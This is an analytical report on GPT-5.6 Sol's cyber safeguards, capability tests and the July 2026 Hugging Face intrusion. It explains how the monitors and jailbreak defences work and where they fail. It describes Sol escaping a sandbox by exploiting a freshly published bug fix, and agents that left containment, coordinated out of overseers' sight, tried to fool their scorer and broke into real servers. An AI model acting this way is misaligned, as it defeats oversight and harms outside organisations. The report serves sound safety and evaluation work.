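If Sol does start to answer, the next layer monitors its activations, the large arrays of numbers a language model computes to produce each word. OpenAI trained classifiers to recognise patterns in these numbers that suggest harmful content is coming. When a classifier finds such a pattern, the system pauses the output to the user while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. These classifiers were new with GPT-5.6. OpenAI uses them for Sol and Terra but not Luna,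 and has to train a separate set for each because the patterns differ between models.

A two-stage system also scans the messages in every conversation. First, fast classifiers check whether the content is about hacking, biology or chemistry. They check only the topic, so they would probably flag a student's homework on network security as well as a criminal's request. Flagged content goes to the safety monitor, a slower reasoning model. The monitor assigns the content to a category in OpenAI's list of threats and blocks it if the category is high-risk.

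With this arrangement, the slow monitor reads only part of the traffic. OpenAI argues that it also leads to better decisions than in the many other systems where classifiers decide alone, because classifiers are less intelligent and harder to change. Engineers can update the reasoning monitor without retraining it from scratch, which helps when somebody reports a new jailbreak. But the monitor never sees a message that every classifier has missed.

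The last layer covers a user's behaviour over many conversations. If an account triggers enough warnings, OpenAI reviews it automatically and, in some cases, manually. The company can then watch the account more closely, block more of its requests, invite the user to apply for trusted access, or suspend or ban the account. Repeated attempts to chain exploits can lead to these measures, so an attacker may face them even if the attempts fail.

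Account enforcement works less well when one account serves many people. A business that builds a product on Sol may have thousands of customers, and banning the business would cut them all off. OpenAI lets such businesses attach an identifier to each customer's requests so that it can act against individual customers, but describes this as optional. It also calls account enforcement a "coarse tool" that may affect legitimate defenders.

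### How much the monitor catches

OpenAI tested the two-stage system on high-risk conversations that specialists had checked, and measured its recall, the share of those conversations it flagged. For hacking, OpenAI reported an overall recall of 80.6%. The other 19.4% would get through unless another layer stopped them. Recall for hacking was 74.9% for users' prompts and 79.8% for the model's answers. For biology and chemistry, overall recall was 94.8%.

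Zvi Mowshowitz, commenting on the nearly identical overall figure in the June card, called the monitor "far from perfect" but added that 81% would still be a good next step if it applied to requests that had already got past Sol's refusals. OpenAI does not say whether it does. The test set consists of difficult cases, so the monitor may catch a larger share of clumsy misuse, though it may catch less of what a skilled attacker writes to avoid it.

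The hacking figures suggest that when the system misses a dangerous prompt, it tends to miss the answer as well. This assumes that all three figures come from the same conversations and that a flag on either the prompt or the answer counts as a detection. If the two checks failed independently, both would miss the same conversation only about 5% of the time (0.251 × 0.202), and overall recall would be about 95%. It was 80.6%, barely better than for answers alone.

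The same problem can arise between layers. An attacker designs a jailbreak to beat all the layers at once, and the requests that get past Sol's refusals may be the ones that the monitor handles worst. If Sol wrongly answered 2% of forbidden requests and the monitor, tested separately, missed 20% of forbidden answers, more than 0.4% of an attacker's requests could succeed. For biology, OpenAI trained the refusals separately from the classifiers to make shared weaknesses less likely. The system card describes no such precaution for hacking.

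Recall does not measure false alarms. A monitor that flagged every conversation would have 100% recall but would make Sol useless for security work. OpenAI did not publish the share of harmless conversations that its monitor flags, so outsiders cannot tell how much the monitor hinders legitimate users at 80.6% recall.

### Why OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks

OpenAI designed the safeguards with three disasters in mind: a break-in to industrial control systems (the computers that run equipment such as power stations), a flaw in widely used software that lets malicious code spread between machines by itself, and an intrusion into international banking systems that costs billions of dollars. OpenAI believes that the groups who might attempt these attacks, such as mid-sized states and criminal gangs, lack some of the skill, staff, equipment or money they would need. The company also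 wants to stop moderately skilled people from attacking large numbers of poorly protected targets.

OpenAI expects such attacks to take dozens to hundreds of turns, so it worries more about a jailbreak that keeps working than about one that works for a single task.

Suppose an attacker needs 100 turns, has to find a new jailbreak for each one, and succeeds 95% of the time. The chance that all 100 succeed is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. For a ten-turn task, it would be about 60%. If the attacker has to start over after every failure, finishing the 100-turn task takes about 3,400 turns on average, and a 200-turn task takes about 570,000. This is what OpenAI means when it says that the attacker's effort rises exponentially.

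The calculation assumes that the outcome of each turn is independent of the others, which isn't true of a universal jailbreak. The attacker needs only one method, and if the safeguards fail to recognise it on the first turn, they will probably fail on the fiftieth too. In the extreme case, a method with a 95% chance of working at all will work on every turn if it works on the first, so the attacker finishes the task 95% of the time instead of 0.6%. Many universal jailbreaks fall between these two cases because the safeguards sometimes block them. To finish a 100-turn task without being blocked half the time, a method has to get through on 99.3% of turns.

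Zvi broadly accepts OpenAI's argument but points out that many jailbreaks could fall between one that works for everything and one that works for a single turn. A single turn can also last for hours or days while the model works on its own. If an attack needed only five such turns, an attacker with a 95% chance of success on each would finish 77% of the time, even if every turn needed a separate jailbreak. As models do more work per turn, long tasks will give OpenAI less protection.

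Zvi's other condition is that attackers cannot automate the search for jailbreaks. If they can, a task that needs 100 different jailbreaks takes computing time rather than months of expert work. AISI already has an automated technique, although it produces universal jailbreaks rather than a new one for each turn. OpenAI also used automated attacks on Sol.

### The automated search

OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on the search, measured in hours on an A100, an older standard AI chip. One such chip would take 80 years to do this. The company combined several techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which an attacking program improves by being rewarded for success. OpenAI says this was black-box testing, so the attacking programs did not have the inside information that AISI's testers had.

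OpenAI then took the best universal jailbreak from the search and ran it on CyberGym, where Sol may need hundreds of tool calls, such as running a command or opening a file, to complete the tasks. OpenAI reported four results:

| Condition | Success on CyberGym |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, blocking off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, blocking on, before fixes | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, blocking on, after fixes | 0% |

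The first two results show that the jailbreak barely reduced Sol's ability. Sol's refusals were presumably the only defence left when OpenAI turned blocking off, and the attack still succeeded on 83.0% of the tasks, so the refusals can hardly have hindered it. The filters accounted for nearly all of the fall from 83.0% to 10.0%.

A success rate of 10.0% on such long tasks means the attack usually got past the individual checks. If a typical task took 200 tool calls and one block ended it, the attack must have got through on about 98.9% of calls. Similarly, the filters could still be missing the attack on most calls despite the later 0%, because blocking it on just 5% of calls would reduce success on a 200-call task to about one in 30,000. An attacker who could resume after a block, or who needed only a few calls, would face much weaker protection than the 0% suggests.

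The 0% result is also weak evidence of protection against jailbreaks that OpenAI has not found, because OpenAI tested the fixes on an attack it already knew about when it made them. The fixes may well stop other attacks too. To find out, OpenAI could have repeated the whole search on the repaired system and reported how well the best new attack worked and how much computing it took to find. The system card contains no such result.

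The card also does not give the number of attempts behind the 0%. If an attack fails on 300 out of 300 tasks, its true success rate could still plausibly be 1%. That could be enough for an attacker with many targets, if OpenAI did not ban the account first.

OpenAI had already reported the fall from 10.0% to 0% in its June card. AISI's rounds are undated and may all have come before the fixes, but if any came after, AISI's testers broke safeguards that had already scored 0% on this test.

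### The four private firms

The four private organisations, which the card does not name, began attacking Sol's safeguards on 3 June and continued for more than a month. They combined manual attacks by experts with automated methods. OpenAI gave them a special connection that behaved like the public product, so they could attack the layers of safeguards together, as a real attacker would have to.

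OpenAI tried the firms' universal jailbreaks on longer tests, including CyberGym and ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into an exploit. It gave the highest priority to attacks that worked on these tests. This follows from its argument about many turns, but it could lead OpenAI to underrate a jailbreak that gets good answers to single questions and fails when the model works alone. A skilled attacker might be able to carry out the remaining steps by hand.

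OpenAI reported fixing everything the firms found, but it did not report how many jailbreaks there were, how long each one took, or how well they worked on the long tests. Readers therefore can't tell whether the firms had more trouble than AISI or roughly the same success.

OpenAI prefers firms that have tested several of its models, because they already know its categories of forbidden content and can work faster. Their experience may also lead them to look in places where OpenAI has already strengthened its defences.

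OpenAI continued the automated and outside testing after launch. It acknowledged in June that no evaluation can cover every product setting or multi-step attack. A team at the company reproduces newly reported jailbreaks, ranks them by seriousness, fixes them and adds them to later tests.

### Ten times more blocking

OpenAI claims that Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than earlier ones, but it does not say which models it compared Sol with, what counts as potentially harmful, or whether it used the same traffic for the comparison.

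The claim probably means that the safeguards block a wider range of activity than before, including more cases that could be either attack or defence. They could catch ten times as large a share of the same attacks only if the earlier safeguards caught less than 10%, which seems unlikely because OpenAI also says that its reasoning monitor performs about as well as the one for GPT-5.5.

A tenfold increase in blocking can therefore bring a much smaller increase in security. For example, if 100 of a million conversations about computer security are malicious, an older system might block 100 conversations, 50 malicious and 50 harmless. A stricter system might block 1,000, of which 80 are malicious and 920 harmless. The stricter system blocks ten times as many conversations but only 60% more malicious ones, and 92% of the conversations it blocks are harmless. It still interrupts fewer than one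 in 1,000 harmless conversations. OpenAI has not published the real numbers, which could be much better or worse than these.

Legitimate users may have to wait while the system checks an answer, or may get a refusal. ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming tool Codex let them retry a blocked request on a less capable model, which may still help them, though less well. OpenAI promised to reduce the disruption over time.

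OpenAI accepts that overblocking "creates a security risk of its own". A defender who cannot test a system may leave a flaw unfixed, while attackers turn to other models or ordinary hacking tools. This is a good argument against careless blocking, but it does not settle how much to block, which depends on how well the safeguards can distinguish defenders from attackers.

In June, Zvi contrasted OpenAI's approach with Anthropic's, which accepts many false alarms to miss fewer dangerous requests. OpenAI claimed to be more precise. The more conservative approach it announced in July appears to have moved it somewhat closer to Anthropic's position.

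Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that by August, many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading companies' models. That month OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol for vetted professionals that it had trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the models on advanced security requests, such as developing exploit chains and bypassing login checks. Sol completed 1.5% of them with all its safeguards on and 2.0% with the filters around the model removed. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. The previous specialist model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about its refusals.

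Removing the filters made almost no difference here because Sol itself refused nearly everything. In the CyberGym test, Sol's refusals hardly mattered, and the filters did nearly all the blocking. Sol's refusals therefore mainly stop people who ask openly, including honest professionals, while stopping someone with a good jailbreak depends largely on the filters.

Sol's 1.5% completion rate is for requests that are unusually easy to misuse, not for security work in general. OpenAI chose those requests when it was introducing a product whose main attraction was that it would answer them. OpenAI has not published a comparable figure for how often the safeguards interrupt permitted work, such as reviewing code and fixing bugs.

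## Measurements of the model's cyber capabilities

Sol, the model whose safeguards AISI's testers broke, could find unknown flaws in widely used products and take over a small, weakly defended company network in a simulation. But in OpenAI's tests, it did not turn a flaw in well-protected software into a complete exploit without help. Nearly all of these results come from tests without a jailbreak, so estimating how dangerous a jailbroken Sol would be requires further assumptions.

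### AISI's tasks and simulated networks

AISI measured Sol's hacking ability before the release with two kinds of exercise. In its capture-the-flag tasks, which each test a narrow skill, a model has to retrieve hidden text, for example by exploiting a flaw in a program. The hardest tasks correspond to ten or more years of cybersecurity experience, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). OpenAI reports that Sol scored 95.0% ± 9.8% on these expert tasks and GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% ± 11.6%. AISI found that no model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

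An intruder in a company network also has to plan, remember what has worked and move from one machine to another. AISI tests these abilities with simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Sol completed the chain in 7 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10.

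Doing Life is a 23-step range with tighter security. Every machine runs antivirus software and the network rejects older protocols, but OpenAI describes the two ranges as similarly difficult. Sol never completed Doing Life, though it reached step 21 in 3 of 10 attempts, compared with 1 of 10 for GPT-5.5. An attack that stalls at step 21 may already have done serious damage, but OpenAI does not say what the last two steps involve.

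AISI concluded that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security (for example, no active defences, little monitoring and a slow response to intrusions), once somebody had given it access and told it to attack. AISI added that its ranges were much simpler and smaller than real company networks. There is also no penalty for setting off alerts in these ranges, whereas in a well-run company the alerts might lead staff to stop the attack at an early step.

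Another AISI range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's card contains no result for Sol on this range, although a break-in to industrial control systems is one of the three disasters OpenAI had in mind when designing the safeguards.

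### Ten attempts per model

Sol succeeded in 7 of its 10 attempts at The Last Ones, and GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10. With so few attempts, a difference this large could be due to chance. If the two models were equally good, nine successes in 20 attempts would be split at least this unevenly about 7% of the time (two-sided Fisher exact test, p = 0.07).

The difference between the two models' success rates is not statistically significant at the usual p-value threshold of 0.05, but it would be at the 0.1 threshold OpenAI uses elsewhere in the card. If AISI had made 20 attempts with each model and found the same success rates, the p-value would have been 0.004. With only ten attempts each, Sol's long-run success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%, and GPT-5.5's from 3% to 56%.

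The article on Mythos gives GPT-5.5's result as 3 of 10 rather than 2 of 10, which would raise the Fisher figure to 0.18. It also reports that the newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, about as many as Sol.

The other two comparisons are weaker. Sol reached step 21 of Doing Life in three of ten attempts and the other model in one of ten, a difference with a p-value of 0.58 on Fisher's exact test. Sol's 10-point lead on the expert tasks has a margin of error of about 15 points, if the published margins are 95% intervals and the two scores are independent. All three comparisons favour Sol, as do most of OpenAI's own tests. Sol is very probably better at hacking, but AISI's results leave the size of its lead very uncertain.

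Cheating may have inflated the scores of both models. AISI saw Sol try to cheat in 12% of the samples in its agentic cyber tests, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. A model might, for instance, find the hidden text by exploiting a fault in the test set-up instead of carrying out the intended attack. AISI announced on 21 July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. OpenAI does not say whether AISI removed successful cheating from Sol's scores. Since the two models tried to cheat about equally often, cheating probably does not explain Sol's lead.

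The scores could also be too low for other reasons. AISI found that models do better with more computing power, and OpenAI treats all its capability results as lower bounds. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6-Cyber extra training in finding zero-days and chaining exploits. Jailbreaking Sol would not give an attacker the benefit of that training, but better tools and more computing time might also improve Sol's performance.

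### OpenAI's tests and the High rating

OpenAI classifies a model as High if the model automates either whole cyber operations or the discovery and exploitation of security flaws. A model is Critical if it can, on its own, either build zero-day exploits for many well-protected systems or carry out new kinds of attack on such systems.

OpenAI used two tests to judge whether Sol had reached High. One was a set of 63 public capture-the-flag challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier OpenAI model, had rarely solved even with a lot of computing power. Sol scored 96.7%, well past OpenAI's threshold. The score is so close to the maximum that the test could hardly distinguish Sol from a much better model. Sol may also have seen some of the solutions in training.

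The other test, CVE-Bench, uses real flaws in web applications. OpenAI didn't tell the model what the flaw was or how the application's code worked, so the model had to probe the application from outside. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges because it had trouble setting up the rest. The GPT-5.6 models did slightly better than their predecessors.

OpenAI used VulnLMP, its most open-ended hacking test, to see whether Sol had reached Critical. In campaigns lasting several days, Sol searched for flaws in widely used, well-protected programs, including browsers. It had the programs' source code and could follow many leads at once. OpenAI did not count a crash as a success. A crash may show that a program mishandles its memory, but an attacker needs to control what happens next, for example by reading secret data, changing it or making the program run different instructions. An attacker may have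 to combine several of these abilities, in what is called a full chain, to finish an attack.

In its best campaigns, Sol found credible memory flaws and sometimes gained limited control over how the program failed. With one flaw, GPT-5.5 had only managed to crash the program, while Sol gained some control over it. But Sol did not produce a full exploit chain or anything else that OpenAI's checks confirmed as Critical. OpenAI attributes this more to Sol's judgement than to its ability to search, saying that Sol had trouble deciding which leads deserved more work and turning crashes into something an attacker could use.

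OpenAI therefore rated Sol High. The High condition on finding and exploiting flaws fits the evidence well, since Sol did both in several tests. There is a good case that Sol did not meet the Critical condition on zero-day exploits, which VulnLMP tests directly. The case was weaker in July for the Critical condition on new kinds of attack. AISI's ranges could not show whether Sol could devise such attacks, because their vulnerabilities were arranged in a route for the model to follow.

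### Irregular's tests on real products

Irregular's search for flaws in off-the-shelf products was part of a benchmark called FrontierCyber. Nobody plants flaws for the model to find. Irregular gives it a goal, such as reading a protected file, and the products keep their normal defences. Sol achieved the goal in 19 of 197 challenges:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
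| Easy | 5 of 44 (11.4%) | 3 of 44 (6.8%) |
| Medium | 10 of 77 (13.0%) | 5 of 80 (6.3%) |
| Hard | 4 of 67 (6.0%) | 3 of 69 (4.3%) |
| Elite | 0 of 9 | 0 of 12 |
| Total | 19 of 197 (9.6%) | 11 of 205 (5.4%) |

Some percentages in OpenAI's card don't match these counts. The card lists Sol at 12% on Medium and 5% on Hard, and GPT-5.5 at 6% on Easy, apparently because OpenAI or Irregular dropped the decimals instead of rounding. The difference between the two models' totals could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p of about 0.13). Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes Sol as only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5.

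The success rate was below 10%, but all 19 successes were break-ins to products in current use. One success would be enough for an attacker willing to target any widely used product, though an attacker who wants to break into one particular phone might well fail with Sol's help.

Irregular published more about the zero-days than OpenAI did. The database flaw also let a user with read-only permission run commands on the computer that hosts the database. Irregular estimates that an experienced specialist would need several days to find and exploit this flaw. The mobile flaw affected several current phones from a major manufacturer, including ones with the latest security updates. Exploiting it only required the victim to install a malicious app. Irregular reported all the flaws to the organisations responsible.

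In another case, Irregular asked Sol to break out of a sandbox, an environment that stops a program from affecting the rest of the computer. In the public record of changes to the sandbox's code, Sol found a bug fix that the developers had added 55 minutes before the test began. It guessed that the fix closed a security hole still open in the installed version, and built an exploit. Sol escaped the sandbox five hours after the fix appeared in the record, and the developers released the fixed version four days later. Sol didn't have to discover the flaw on its own, because the fix showed where to look. Software makers that develop in public may therefore reveal security holes to attackers several days before releasing the fixed version.

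GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe of the zero-days, so people with a working jailbreak of GPT-5.5 could in principle have obtained them before Sol existed.

Irregular also tested Sol on CyScenarioBench, a set of long attacks with many stages. Sol solved 7 of 11 scenarios at least once but succeeded in only 28% of attempts on average. On Irregular's set of 22 shorter tasks, its success rate was 98% for attacking networks and 91% for finding and exploiting flaws, but only 56% for avoiding detection. Irregular concluded that Sol could not reliably carry out many kinds of operation from start to finish. Sol did worse when it had to stay consistent over a long task or make quick decisions.

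### Zero Energy and the newer models

Later in 2026, AISI tested Sol on Zero Energy, a harder range that imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes a network with no planted route for the attacker, so a model had to find one that the designers did not know about. Sol failed every attempt. Its successors, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

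The models started on a machine with network access but had no company account. They had to take control of the research division's Windows computers by recovering a scrambled form of an administrator's password. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 12 successes for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

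This range comes much closer than The Last Ones to testing the Critical condition on new kinds of attack. According to Constantin, AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached Critical. If so, Sol's failure supports its lower rating. The range was easier than AISI intended, because a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services directly. Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed. The network also had no security team watching it. AISI thinks a bigger budget, better tools or human guidance could improve models' results on the range, so Sol might do better with them.

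Irregular found a similar gap between Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges and Sol solved 34. Neither solved an Elite one. Sol's scores are not comparable with those in the July report because Irregular had changed the set of challenges. Its overall success rate rose from 9.6% to 15.0%, and its rate on Hard challenges rose from 6% to 17%, which was now higher than its rate on Easy ones. Irregular assigns these difficulty labels by prediction, before testing, so they are a poor guide to which products Sol could break into.

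OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. On a private set of 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, Astra was much more likely than Sol to succeed in running its own code, and it used far less text. It also found two zero-days during the test and used them in an exploit.

Before Sol's release, the AI Security Institute had estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. By December 2026, Sol's scores were well below the best models' scores.

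### From test scores to misuse

A capability score overstates what a member of the public could get from Sol if the testers had switched the safeguards off. Irregular confirms that it tested Sol without the cyber safeguards used for the public version, and warns against treating its results as a direct assessment of how people could misuse that version. AISI also disabled the safeguards for Zero Energy. For the other main tests, OpenAI's card does not specify:

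| Test | Sol's result | Safeguards | Published result with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI expert tasks | 95.0% | Not stated | None |
| The Last Ones | 7 of 10 | Not stated | None |
| Doing Life | 0 of 10 | Not stated | None |
| Zero Energy | No successes | Off | None |
| OpenAI capture-the-flag | 96.7% | Not stated | None |
| VulnLMP | Partial exploits | Not stated | None |
| FrontierCyber | 19 of 197 | Off | None |
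| CyberGym | 83.6% | Not stated | 83.0%, with blocking off |

AISI probably reduced the safeguards for its July tests as well. In OpenAI's August comparison, Sol refused nearly all of the advanced security requests, even without the filters. A model that refused that often would not score 95.0% on expert hacking tasks unless it identified them as harmless exercises.

It is fairly safe to assume that a jailbroken Sol would score similarly on short tasks, because OpenAI's automated jailbreak barely reduced Sol's ability and AISI's jailbreaks appeared to preserve it. But neither AISI nor OpenAI has published results from running a jailbroken Sol on a cyber range, so the claim that it would complete The Last Ones in about 7 of 10 attempts is an extrapolation.

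With the filters on, the extrapolation could be badly wrong. OpenAI's best automated jailbreak completed 10.0% of the CyberGym tasks before the fixes, or about 12% of those it could complete with blocking off. If The Last Ones takes five times as many tool calls, each call carries the same independent risk of a block, and a single block ends the attack, the jailbreak would complete the whole range about once in 40,000 attempts. Assuming independence may greatly underestimate the attacker's chances, and the attacker might also be able to resume after a block. Some of AISI's jailbreaks seem to have worked much better than OpenAI's, since they let Sol finish long tasks. AISI could find out by running one of them on The Last Ones with every safeguard on.

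Real networks are also harder to attack because a criminal usually has to break in first, whereas the attacker in The Last Ones starts inside. Sol's ability to find zero-days might help with breaking in, but no published test combined breaking into a real product with attacking the network behind it. A company may also notice the attack, and Sol was mediocre at avoiding detection.

However, many organisations have weak defences, and an attacker can try many of them. OpenAI describes the gains of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as "broad but shallow". AISI's finding about small, weakly defended networks supports OpenAI's concern about attacks on many such targets at once. If a jailbroken Sol succeeded against only 1% of 1,000 such networks, it would still break into ten.

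The tests also measured what Sol could do alone. A skilled attacker could step in where Sol tends to go wrong, for example by choosing which crash to investigate further, and might find Sol's partial exploits in VulnLMP very useful. The published scores don't measure how much this help would add, and Zorz notes that AISI did not measure it on Zero Energy either. Sol's failure to complete an attack alone is therefore only limited reassurance about what a skilled attacker could do with it.

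How much a jailbreak helps attackers also depends on what other models they can use. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, where its developer cannot monitor its use or ban anyone. In its July comparison, AISI found that the best open-weight models did about as well at hacking as closed models from four to seven months earlier. The leading open-weight model, GLM-5.2, got about as far on The Last Ones as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

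A stronger open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, was due later that month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that it performed significantly below the best hacking models. The Decoder reported that it helped with exploits and attacks without objecting. An attacker in July could therefore use Kimi K3 without a jailbreak, but would need one to use the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol.

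If open-weight models continued to lag by four to seven months, they would match Sol between November 2026 and February 2027, and attackers would then have much less reason to jailbreak it. AISI cautions that its measurements do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so they could take longer to catch up with Sol.

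## What the model did in real incidents

GPT-5.6 Sol acted against real organisations during two evaluations in July 2026, one run by OpenAI and one by AISI. In both, the testers had switched off some of the model's safeguards to measure how well it could hack, and Sol went beyond the test while trying to complete it. No user jailbroke the model in either incident, so the incidents are evidence of what Sol does without those safeguards but not of how easily an outsider can get past them.

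### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure over a weekend (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The system had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform.

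The company did not know which model had attacked it, and suggested it was either a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight one. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attack had been carried out by two of its own models, Sol and an unreleased model that it described as even more capable. OpenAI had been running them on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve hidden text.

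OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives more detail. Each agent, a running copy of a model with its own task and tools, was supposed to work alone and without internet access. The agents reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in a service that supplied them with software. They then found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and used these and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to break in. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

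The agents reached the internet on 8 July, the day before OpenAI released Sol to the public. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had already seen an agent using an unauthorised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp how significant these findings were.

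OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved as intended. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

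Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had first explained the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. The agents already had a way to generate the hidden text, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

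### Which model did what

In August, OpenAI attributed most of the intrusion to the unreleased model, an internal research model about the same size as Sol. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes it as the main driver. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release it. Wijk and colleagues estimated that it accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack and Sol for about 5%.

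According to OpenAI, Sol agents did the following:

- One used exposed credentials to create a new repository on Hugging Face's platform.
- One repeated an exploit that another agent had already used, ran code on a production server and obtained temporary credentials. Hugging Face's systems denied its attempts to get further.
- One copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one, and another read ten protected rows of a different dataset.
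- One used exposed credentials to add a label to a software package in an account on another company's platform.

Sol agents broke into a real company's production systems without any person telling them to, but they relied heavily on what other agents had found. Nothing in the published record suggests that Sol could have carried out the whole intrusion alone.

Sol made up a small share of the attackers partly because it made up a small share of the agents on the message board. Of the 1,196 transcripts that the outside researchers matched to the board, 122 came from Sol. If Sol supplied 5% of about 700 attackers, roughly 35 of its 122 agents (29%) took part, compared with about 62% of the internal model's agents. These figures are rough and cover only agents that had already found the board.

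A later experiment gives less reason to think that Sol was restrained. In a simulation, OpenAI added tempting targets to the security infrastructure surrounding the hardest ExploitGym tasks. Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never tried.

The outside investigation also has an unusual weakness, because the researchers used Sol to analyse the transcripts, which were very long. They spent about $400,000 worth of computing credits on this. They caught Sol making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. They did not catch it lying to protect those agents, but were not confident they would have noticed.

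### The missing safeguards and the system card

OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking. The agents had neither the standing instructions that tell OpenAI's public products to stay within bounds nor the "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. OpenAI also did not run its monitoring of models' written reasoning on these evaluations.

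OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could make attacks on outside infrastructure more than 100 times less likely in tests. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It concluded that the safeguards it used in production at the time would have prevented the incident.

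That is plausible for a model that strays while doing a legitimate task. It is less reassuring about an attacker with a jailbreak, who would ask the model to break in and could already get past the classifiers. But a jailbreak would not recreate the July conditions. Some of OpenAI's agents could reason for far longer than its public products allow, hundreds of them shared their discoveries, and none had a user account that OpenAI could ban.

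OpenAI wrote in its July system card that Sol could not carry out end-to-end attacks on hardened targets in its tests. Seven weeks later, OpenAI concluded in its technical report that agents working together could "successfully attack hardened production environments". Both statements can be true, because the card was about Sol, while a different model carried out most of the July activity. "Hardened" is also OpenAI's own description, and the agents entered these systems partly by using exposed credentials.

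Still, the incident makes the card's statement less reassuring. Sol did not have to invent an exploit to run code on Hugging Face's servers, because another agent had already demonstrated one that worked. An attacker could similarly give Sol an exploit from elsewhere and have it carry out the rest of the attack. Sol had the source code in VulnLMP, but OpenAI wrote in July that the intrusion showed advanced models finding new ways into real systems without source code.

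### The dispute over the Critical level

Four days after OpenAI's disclosure, several AI policy specialists argued in Fortune (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*) that OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level of the company's Preparedness Framework. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI singled out the internal model. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought "a plain reading" of the rules supported this. The models had worked independently over a weekend, tried different lines of attack and chained several zero-days.

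The rating matters because OpenAI had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Deciding not to release the internal model does not remove that obligation, because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during a Critical model's development "irrespective of deployment plans".

Johnston also gave the best counterargument. The Critical condition on zero-day exploits requires exploits "of all severity levels" in many systems, but the July exploits may not have included the most severe kind, and they affected only a few organisations' systems.

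The experts' case is stronger on the condition about new kinds of attack on hardened targets. Nobody had suggested Hugging Face as a target, and the agents worked out a route from exposed credentials to administrator-level control. Meeting the condition depends on whether Hugging Face counts as hardened, whether the strategy was new, and whether what 700 cooperating agents achieved counts as one model's ability. OpenAI's later description of Hugging Face supports the experts on the first point.

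The argument is much weaker for Sol than for the internal model. The experts spoke a month before OpenAI published its account of what each model did, and Sol's known actions fall far short of a complete attack of its own.

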